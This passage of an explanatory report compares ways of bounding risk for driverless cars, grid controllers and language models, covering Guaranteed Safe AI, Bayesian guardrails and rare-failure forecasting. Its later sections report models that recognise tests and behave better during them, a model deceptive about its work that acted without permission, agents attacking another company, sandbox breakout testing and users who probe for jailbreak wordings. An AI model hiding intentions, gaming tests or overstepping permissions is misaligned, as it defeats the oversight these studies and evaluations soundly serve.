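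The researchers in the 2025 study worked for Waymo, although the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* reviewed the paper and the crash reports came from a federal database. The choice of human benchmark also matters because police records miss many crashes. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that official figures leave out 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes, which would make human drivers look safer than they are.

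Other choices could make the comparison too easy for the driverless car. The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers, and drunk driving is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes in figures Kalra and Paddock cite. Removing those crashes while leaving the mileage unchanged would lower the national death rate to about 0.64 per 100 million miles. Showing that a driverless car is no worse would then take about 466 million miles without a death. The human rate also changes over time, falling from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because vehicles became safer.

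Crash rates can also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after some of its cars drove past stopped school buses. A comparison of injury crashes would not have revealed that fault. The repair changed the software, so the miles driven before it are only indirect evidence about the new version.

### Deploying in stages

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the resulting dilemma, in which only large-scale use can resolve the uncertainty about safety, but that uncertainty is a reason to avoid large-scale use. The paper proposes basing the decision to deploy on testing, sound engineering, a good safety culture and feedback after deployment.

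A company can also start with a few cars and add more as evidence accumulates. Peter Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping". According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), they consider the practice inevitable and offer a conservative Bayesian method for limiting its risk. At each stage, it gives a lower bound on the chance of completing a limited amount of further driving without a failure.

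Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which applies to an observer with no prior knowledge, a fleet that has driven 10 million miles without a death has a 91% chance of driving the next million without one. Its chance of reaching 275 million miles without a death is only 10/275, or about 4%. Dividing the journey into stages does not change that figure, but it lets the company stop after the first death, or preferably after an earlier warning such as a series of near misses.

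Developers may have a strong prior that their car is 100 times safer than human drivers. If they are right, its chance of causing a death in the first 275 million miles is about 3%. Most of the risk comes from the possibility that they are wrong, and a small first fleet limits how many people are exposed to that mistake. For this to work, the company needs a rule for when the fleet may grow and when it must stop.

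### Approval without advance proof

Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot schemes and regulations that change as evidence comes in. Britain, the European Union and the United States all allow deployment without hundreds of millions of test miles, but they ask for different things beforehand.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than the average for all drivers, which includes drunk and reckless ones. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the regulator can investigate incidents and suspend or withdraw authorisation. In 2025, the government said it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026, before the full scheme took effect.

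The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires approval before sale. Authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management, review its safety case and carry out tests, and the manufacturer must report on safety once the vehicles are in use. The regulation sets an indicative target of at most one death per ten million hours of operation. Showing this by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 miles per hour. Manufacturers therefore have to rely mostly on other evidence, including simulations whose credibility they must justify.

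The United States does not require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes and lights and do not test how well software drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate defects and order recalls, and since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles.

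Some states add their own rules. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. In October 2023, it suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's competitor Cruise after another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which struck and then dragged her. California also accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging. A permit can limit the harm from a car that turns out to be unsafe only if the company reports such incidents fully.

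## The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Driverless cars reached public roads without advance proof of their safety, and regulators rely on recalls and suspended permits if something goes wrong. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter rule for AI systems whose failures could be catastrophic. Above some level of risk, the developer would have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee. The 17 researchers include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who also worked on Reluplex. They call their approach guaranteed safe AI, or GS AI.

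Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. An advanced system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. They suggest that a car which drives a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once per million miles, but the zero-failure formula from the first section gives that claim only 63% confidence. They add that the record would no longer apply if other drivers became more aggressive around driverless cars.

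### Three components and their levels

A GS AI system needs three things:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A specification states which effects are acceptable. Ideally, the public would help to decide how much risk to allow.
- A verifier checks the system against the specification, assuming that the world model is right. It produces evidence that others can check, such as a proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure.

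The verifier can check the AI system itself or each of its outputs. If it checks outputs, a company could let an opaque neural network propose actions and use a much simpler program to approve them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect world models to be easier to understand than the policies that act in them. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than any program that plays the game well.

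They rank the options for each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Verdicts of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, checked against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
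| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few simple properties | Test templates with random content |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics | Logical rules, with neural networks linking some terms to the world | Automated search for failures, using outputs only |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI assembles from parts that humans have audited | The same search, using internal states too |
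| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | Valid upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

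Dalrymple and colleagues consider Level 8 the minimum for a verifier that gives strong guarantees. But a strong verifier does not make up for a weak world model. For example, Bak and Tran's collision proofs would count as Level 9, even though they assume perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight.

### A controller for the electricity grid

Dalrymple and colleagues outline eight uses for GS AI, from translating computer code to stabilising the climate, but they do not work through any of them in numbers. An electricity grid is simple enough to follow from start to finish. Britain's grid runs at 50 hertz (Hz), and its frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. Suppose that a neural network decides which batteries should charge and discharge, and tries to keep costs low. Apart from the frequency limits, these figures are invented:

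1. The specification requires the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz, with at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving that range in any hour.
2. The world model describes what happens when a power station fails. If the grid loses P megawatts and its spinning generators store E megawatt-seconds of energy, the frequency falls by 50P/(2E) hertz per second. The model assumes that E is at least 150,000, that the frequency is at least 49.8 Hz before the failure, and that reserve batteries replace the lost power within 1.5 seconds.
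3. The verifier looks for the worst case, which combines the largest loss with the least stored energy, the slowest batteries and the lowest starting frequency. For a loss of 1,200 megawatts, the frequency falls by 0.2 Hz per second for 1.5 seconds, from 49.8 to 49.5 Hz. Every smaller loss is therefore safe too, provided that the controller keeps 1,200 megawatts of batteries in reserve.
4. A small program adds up the reserve in each plan that the network proposes and rejects any plan with less than 1,200 megawatts. Nobody has to prove anything about the network itself.
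5. The chance of a larger loss is at most 5 in 100,000 per hour, and the chance that the batteries fail to respond is at most 3 in 100,000. The total risk is therefore at most 8 in 100,000, which is below the limit of 10 in 100,000.

A similar check would cover sudden drops in demand. If both checks pass, the operator runs the controller for the next hour. Otherwise, the existing control system remains in use.

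While the controller runs, a monitor compares the grid with the model. If the frequency falls faster than the model allows, or too few batteries are available, the monitor switches control to a backup system. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that simply switching off the AI may be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car. For the grid, the backup could be the conventional control system, with power cuts for some customers as a last resort.

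The calculation still assumes that the world model is right. If the model goes wrong with probability at most ε in each of n periods, a system proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. An ε of 1 in 100,000 per hour would raise the grid's hourly risk to only 9 in 100,000. Over a year of 8,760 hours, though, the model could have an 8% chance of going wrong at least once. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again, but renewal reduces this risk only if someone finds and corrects the model's errors.

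The British power cut of 9 August 2019 is an example of such an error. After a lightning strike, an offshore wind farm, a gas-fired power station and many small generators together stopped supplying nearly 1,900 megawatts. The operator held about 1,000 megawatts in reserve. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and automatic equipment disconnected about a million customers. If two failures each have a 1 in 1,000 chance, a model that treats them as independent would put the chance of both at 1 in a million, but a single lightning strike can cause both.

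### Bounding harm when several models fit the data

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, replace the single world model with a set of competing theories. Each theory has a prior and a posterior probability, as in the driverless-car calculations, and predicts a probability of harm for any proposed action. Suppose, with invented figures, that three theories remain:

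| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 50% |

The posterior-weighted average prediction is 0.77%. If the limit is 1%, a guardrail that used this average would allow the action, even though the real risk is 50% if C is true. Bengio and colleagues therefore base the bound on a cautious theory that is still plausible.

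For i.i.d. data, the chosen theory is the one with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. Here that is theory C, with a product of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. With enough data, the true theory will almost surely have the highest posterior. Any theory with a higher product must then predict at least as much harm as the true theory, so the chosen theory's prediction is an upper bound on the true risk. However, the theorem does not give the amount of data needed.

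Data from an agent that learns as it acts are not i.i.d., and Bengio and colleagues also derive bounds for that case. Such a bound can rest on the betting argument from the robot-arm tests. A gambler who bets against the true theory has at most a δ chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 1/δ. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

posterior of the true theory > δ × prior of the true theory

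at every point in time. If the true theory had a prior of at least 10% and δ is 1%, its posterior will probably never fall below 0.1%. The guardrail can then take the highest harm prediction among all theories above 0.1%, which in the example is again 50%.

This blocks the action. If A is true, the action's risk was only 0.1%, and the guardrail has prevented something useful. More data might rule out C, but if only the blocked action could produce those data, the guardrail may block it forever. More theories make the problem worse. With a million equally likely theories and δ = 1%, any theory with a posterior above one in 100 million can block an action.

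The bound also depends on several conditions:

- The true theory must be in the set. If it is missing, the posterior may settle on a theory that predicts the data well but is wrong about harm.
- The posterior probabilities must be accurate. Computing them exactly is usually impossible for a rich set of theories, so a practical system would have to approximate them.
- The system needs a reliable way to tell what counts as harm. An agent might otherwise tamper with the record so that harm goes unnoticed.

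The limit also applies to each action separately. A thousand independent actions, each with a 0.5% risk of harm, together have a 99% chance of causing harm at least once.

Bengio and colleagues tried their guardrails in a small simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards, and some choices can cause an explosion that ends the game. The experiment illustrates the tradeoff between preventing explosions and earning rewards. In this game, the set of theories includes the true one. That condition would be the hardest to meet in the real world, and the experiment does not test it.

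### Proving a network's accuracy from its weights

The grid's verifier checked each plan but not the network that produced it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) instead proved lower bounds on a network's accuracy from its weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal calculations produce its answers. They applied it to 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each had a single layer and had learned to pick the largest of a few numbers.

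One way to prove the accuracy of such a network is to run it on every possible input, which gives the exact figure. This takes 64⁴, or about 17 million, runs for sequences of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, but more than 10¹⁸ runs for sequences of ten.

A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the network works. If the network attends most to the largest number and then copies it, a verifier can group similar sequences and check only the worst case in each group. For example, grouping sequences by their largest, second-largest and last numbers would give at most 64³ (about 262,000) groups. The verifier counts a group as correct only if its worst case is correct, so the bound may be well below the true accuracy. The bound is still valid if the explanation is poor, but it will be lower.

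Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds, and explanations that matched the network more closely gave tighter ones. Gross and colleagues therefore suggest grading explanations by how tight a bound they give. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts this idea and uses proof length to measure how simple an explanation is.

The main obstacle was that small unexplained errors add up. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 effects, each of which changes an answer's score by 0.1 in one direction or the other. If the directions are random, the total is typically about 0.1 × √100 = 1. A proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, for a total of 10. If the right answer leads by 3, the network will almost always be correct, but the proof cannot show it. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might accept guarantees for typical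 errors instead of the worst ones, which would give up the certainty of a proof.

In 2024, Wu and colleagues extended the method to other small networks, which had learned the multiplication table of a mathematical group. They proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of these networks. These tasks have a known right answer for every input, which makes accuracy easy to define.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

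Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that GS AI cannot deliver everything it promises. A proof is about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world can be no better than the model it relies on. Dickson argues that the most serious threats involve systems too complex to model, such as the human body, and that even with a model, nobody could measure their starting conditions precisely enough.

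*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes eight uses, one of which is a machine that makes DNA to order and should reject sequences that could help someone produce a pathogen. If the specification is a fixed list of forbidden sequences, the verifier needs no model of disease, but the machine will still make dangerous sequences that are not on the list. For the machine to reject those too, the world model has to predict which molecules cause disease.

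Dalrymple and colleagues give several replies to the general objection. First, a world model can include uncertainty about itself, so that a poor model leads to a weaker guarantee instead of a false one. The model can also allow a range of human behaviour, and the verifier can check every possibility. This is sound, but the guarantee may be too weak to use. In the aircraft case, no controller could have guaranteed safety against a faster intruder that was free to do anything.

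Proponents also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans against humanity would need an accurate understanding of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This reply is less convincing. Such an AI needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the specification is meant to exclude. The AI's knowledge may also exist only in a form that people can't inspect.

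Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and with a world model they are at least written down. This is an advantage because a regulator can challenge a written assumption. But tests and proofs rely on different assumptions. A road test can work without equations for traffic, as long as future roads resemble those in the test. The grid proof holds only if its equations and its list of things that can fail are both right. It therefore makes sense to use tests to look for errors in the model, as was done with flight trials for the drone's simulator.

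### Can anyone specify harm?

The grid's specification required only that the frequency stay within a set range. Even that leaves a loophole, since a controller could keep the frequency steady by cutting off customers whenever supply ran short. The operator would have to add a limit on power cuts, and then perhaps a rule about which customers can lose power.

The problem is much harder for a chatbot, because whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do with it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a simple substitute for harm may stop matching real harm once a capable system optimises against it. Learning the specification from human choices does not solve this, because different sets of preferences can explain the same choices, even with unlimited data.

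"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the system should do. It suggests starting with narrow properties and specifying the behaviour of whole systems instead of their parts. Requiring that a car not hit a pedestrian, for instance, is much easier than defining mathematically what a pedestrian looks like. AI could also help by finding cases where two proposed specifications give different answers.

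These suggestions work best for systems with narrow tasks. They do not yet include a usable definition of harm for a general assistant, and nobody knows how to achieve the most ambitious level in the table, a complete account of what people want.

### Do proofs scale?

Formal proofs have taken too much labor for most software. According to Nora Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years.

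Dalrymple and colleagues predicted that AI would do much of this work, while Dickson doubted that AI would help enough before it became dangerous. The prediction now looks good for software. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, on which general-purpose models wrote code that passed verification 82% of the time in one proof language, but 44% and 27% in two others. A checker can confirm each proof mechanically, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote it. But the benchmark supplied the specifications, and Ammann says that getting the specification and its assumptions right for a real system is still hard. Faster proofs also don't resolve Dickson's main objection, which was about models of the physical world.

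Even with faster proofs, no checker can correctly label every possible program as safe or harmful. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, causes harm if the verdict is "safe", and does nothing if the verdict is "harmful", so either verdict would be wrong. Alan Turing used this kind of argument in 1936 to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to all non-trivial properties of what programs compute.

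These theorems rule out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular program is safe. A gatekeeper can also block any program that has not been proved safe. It will then block some harmless programs, but it never has to approve a harmful one.

The theorems also do not apply to a system with a finite number of possible states, because a checker could in principle examine them all. A neural network that performs a fixed calculation always stops, so verification programs can check the aircraft networks, although the number of cases is an obstacle. An AI agent that writes and runs new code without limit is closer to the general programs in Turing's argument, but a developer can still verify a barrier around the agent, such as the program that checks the grid's reserve.

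### ARIA's programme in late 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, set out to put the idea into practice through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, ARIA originally wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus for letting powerful AI act only through a gatekeeper.

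The electricity grid was one of the intended applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes a project called SAGEflex, in which learned policies would coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. The project's researchers said a lack of safety guarantees had kept the industry from adopting such policies. They planned to write safety specifications and build test problems and software.

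ARIA has since changed course twice. In late 2025, it cancelled an £18 million competition to develop specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills soon. ARIA moved the money to mathematical tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. The programme also funds 22 theory projects on the languages those tools will use.

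ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems such as energy networks and made cybersecurity its main application. Existing projects could finish, and a few might receive extensions. The original plan had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says events had disproved this. A gatekeeper cannot reduce the risk from a powerful model that anyone can use without it. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director in 2026, also thought international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

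By late 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The projects will test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, including code on millions of Android phones. In September, ARIA opened a further call for teams to work in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking each verified system. An earlier, similar programme by DARPA, the American defence research agency, produced verified flight-control software that expert attackers could not break.

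These projects would make software safer against attackers, including those who use AI, but they would not prove that a general-purpose AI system is safe. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports that Dalrymple now thinks the science needed to rely on advanced AI systems is unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure, and that the next best option is to control and limit the damage.

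ARIA has described progress on some of the earlier applications. A team working on drug supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the chains. But ARIA's account of the programme includes no measured safety result for that project or for a controller running a real grid. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

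## Releasing a general-purpose language model

ARIA's projects may produce proofs about software, but nobody has a comparable proof for the language models behind products such as ChatGPT. A company that gives a model one narrow task can have staff review each answer, but this is not possible for a general-purpose model, which millions of people use for tasks they choose themselves. Before release, the developer's evidence comes mostly from tests, which are few compared with the model's later uses.

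Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million. Over a billion queries, it will give about 1,000. Test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). A test of 3,000 queries has only a 0.3% chance of producing a dangerous answer. If it produces none, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate below 1 in 1,000, which still allows up to a million failures in a billion queries. Bounding the rate at one in a million takes 3 million queries without a failure.

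Choosing test queries cleverly doesn't reduce that number unless the tester knows something about where the faults are. If every possible query has an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering a fault, the chance that m queries all miss is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᵐ, whichever queries the tester picks. That chance falls to 5% only when m reaches 3 million. Real faults cluster around particular topics and phrasings, and a tester can use this, but the conclusion then depends on an assumption about how faults cluster.

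### Forecasting from near misses

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI developer Anthropic, make an assumption of this kind. Each answer is either harmful or harmless, and every query has some probability of producing a harmful one, which they call its elicitation probability. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 looks safe in an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability is 0.01%.

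Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. It indicates roughly how risky the worst of n queries will be. The method works as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of queries that score higher.
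4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

A straight line in these units means that −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. Suppose, using invented figures, that the riskiest one in 100 test queries has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest one in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Two more tenfold steps shrink it to −2.67 and then −1.78, so the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries is 10^(−1.78), or about 1.7%.

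The same curve gives the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once. This can be high even if each query's risk is low. With 100,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁵, the aggregate risk is 63%.

To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to predict the results for much larger sets. In a separate test, they had Claude generate 100,000 sets of instructions that assign a model a role, such as a medical assistant. They then measured how likely Claude was, under each set, to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. The table converts their average errors into factors and compares the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all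 the scores:

| Forecast | Typical error | Typical error with a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the worst query about a dangerous substance | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of such queries above a risk threshold, from 1,000 test queries | 6 times | 11,000 times |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 20 times | 320 times |
| Share of role instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 times | 13,000 times |

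The forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A developer can use them to anticipate a failure that no test has yet produced, but they are not guarantees, because they may be wrong by a factor of 50 and have no confidence level. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the tail approaches one of these, the Gumbel, and that the ten highest scores are far enough into the tail for that shape to apply. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a query contains a phrase that appears in one in 100,000 queries. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including that phrase. If the phrase is missing, the ten highest scores probably won't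 reveal the problem.

Measuring elicitation probabilities also takes a lot of computation. In most of the experiments, the researchers instead used the probability of one fixed harmful text, although a model can word the same instructions in many ways. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses this by steering a model towards harmful answers so that they are common enough to study, then using the results to estimate how often the original model would give one. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead proposes fine-tuning agents so that their rare failures are easier to forecast.

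### Rare outputs in small models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a model picks a particular next token (a word or part of a word) when given random strings of text or code. They used small transformers, with one, two or four layers, so that they could measure the true frequencies by running each model more than 4 billion times on each type of string. The tokens they studied came up between once in 100,000 and once in a billion strings, but each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

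Their most accurate methods used importance sampling, the reweighting technique from the advertising case. The program searches for strings that make the model pick the token, samples many strings like them, and weights each one to correct for the search. If a tenth of the new strings produce the token, and each of these is a million times as common in the new sample as in the original distribution, the estimate is 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 10 million.

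The other approach, activation extrapolation, does not need to find such a string. The best version records the model's internal activations, the numbers from which it computes its choice, for many ordinary strings. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so about 65,000 strings give more than 4 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations for which the model would pick the token.

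This treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated quantities can depend on each other. If x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, although x determines x².

Activation extrapolation was less accurate than importance sampling in these tests, but it may work where a search fails. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. No search can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

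In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that doesn't need this adjustment, and a new method that breaks a rare event into steps. If one case in ten passes each of seven successive thresholds, the event has a probability of one in 10 million. The new method works with internal activations, so it doesn't have to search for text, but it depends on a fitted description of what normal activations look like.

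Which method performed better depended on the penalty for each kind of error. Wu and Hilton's score penalizes an estimate ten times too low by 6.7 points and one ten times too high by only 1.4. Activation extrapolation can do better under such a score because it tends to overestimate rare events. With roughly equal penalties, the new method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer model. A developer deciding on a release should worry more about underestimates, but a method that overestimated in these experiments may underestimate on another model.

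Only one of these approaches proves a limit on the failure rate:

| Method | What it establishes | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Random test without failures | Upper bound on the failure rate, with a confidence level | Queries in use come from the tested distribution |
| Importance sampling | Estimate that is correct on average | The search reaches the inputs that cause most failures |
| Activation extrapolation | Estimate only | The two parts of the activations are independent |
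| Parulekar and Liu's method | Estimate only | The fitted description of activations is accurate |
| Jones and colleagues' forecast | Extrapolation only | The tail has the assumed shape |

An importance-sampling estimate can also prove that a model is too dangerous to release. The estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so the chance that it exceeds 20 times the true failure rate is at most 5%. A twentieth of the estimate is therefore a 95% lower bound on the failure rate. Proving that the model is safe would be more useful, but the estimate cannot do this, because a search that misses the dangerous inputs gives an estimate near zero.

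These experiments are far from a real release. Wu and Hilton studied single tokens, and they say the failures people worry about probably involve long outputs or actions in the outside world. They suggest using a second model to judge whether an output is such a failure. This would define the failure precisely enough to estimate its probability, but the estimate would include the second model's mistakes.

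### Users who search for failures

Even a valid bound applies only to queries like those in the test, and some users deliberately look for queries unlike them. If a request for dangerous instructions succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, someone who tries 3,000 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. After one success, that person can publish the wording for thousands of others to copy. Jones and colleagues tested only adversaries who do not adapt to the model's answers.

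A small shift between the training and real distributions can greatly increase a very low failure rate. In the drone section, a shift of B = 0.02 allowed a crash rate of 10% to rise to 16.5%. The same shift allows a failure rate of one in a million to rise to about 0.29%, nearly 3,000 times as high, because a small change in what people ask can make a very rare kind of query far more common.

Harm can also develop over a conversation. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports on a November 2026 Anthropic paper warning that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations. A model may refuse to provide information at first, then provide it after the user gradually changes the context.

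New tools and longer tasks also add risk, because every extra action is another chance for a serious mistake. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited access. OpenAI concluded that a test is most useful when its tasks resemble real ones in content and length.

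This advice helps with known uses, but a developer cannot sample tasks that customers have not invented yet. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the settings of the test.

### Models that recognise a test

A test may also fail because the model can distinguish it from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. Given one test and one example of real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Models and people were both better at identifying tests in which the AI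 acts as an agent.

That experiment shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they behave differently as a result. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) provides evidence that they do. Training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common. The true improvement may therefore be smaller than measured.

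Running more tests does not solve this problem because, as with the hospital records, more data only narrows the interval around the wrong value. Suppose that a model would misbehave in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. The measured rate will be about 0.1%. With a million tests, the 95% upper bound will be about 0.105%, roughly a tenth of the true rate.

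A tester who knew which tests the model had recognised could discard them, but the model's written reasoning is only a partial guide, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Building tests from real tasks helps more, as does monitoring the model after release, when there is no test to recognise. Wu and Hilton suggest drawing inputs from a distribution wide enough to give every possible real input some probability, then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic. Their current methods are far from able to do this for a large model.

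In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The guidelines advise developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also advise against showing a model's reasoning to automated graders, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide its intentions.

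### OpenAI's release decisions in 2026

The same guidelines called safety cases an "aspirational north star". A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI said it would be difficult to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new kinds of complexity emerge at each level of capability.

At about the same time, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained the decision in a Wall Street Journal interview that appears in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

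OpenAI based this decision on a comparison in which the new model did worse than a baseline. That required only enough test failures to show the difference, not a bound on the risk of serious harm. Such evidence can justify withholding a model. A model that passes the same comparison is no worse than its predecessor on those tests, but both could still be unsafe.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described three stages, with a safety review required to advance. Models first run in isolated research environments, then OpenAI employees use them for practical work, and then they become available outside the company. During training, when the developers know least about a model's behaviour, they rely mainly on isolation and monitoring, and frontier models have no live internet access. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environments to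 find weaknesses. This followed an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI cites the incident as a reason not to rely on isolation alone.

Releasing a model in stages limits the harm from a mistake, as it did for driverless cars. But a model's good behaviour with employees is weak evidence of how it will behave with hostile users, so each new stage also needs evidence about the people and tools it adds.

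Developers publish many failure rates on particular tests, but none appears to have published an upper bound on the probability that a released general-purpose model will cause serious harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the release of a model with dangerous capabilities once the risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model also describes the risk in words, as very low but not completely negligible.

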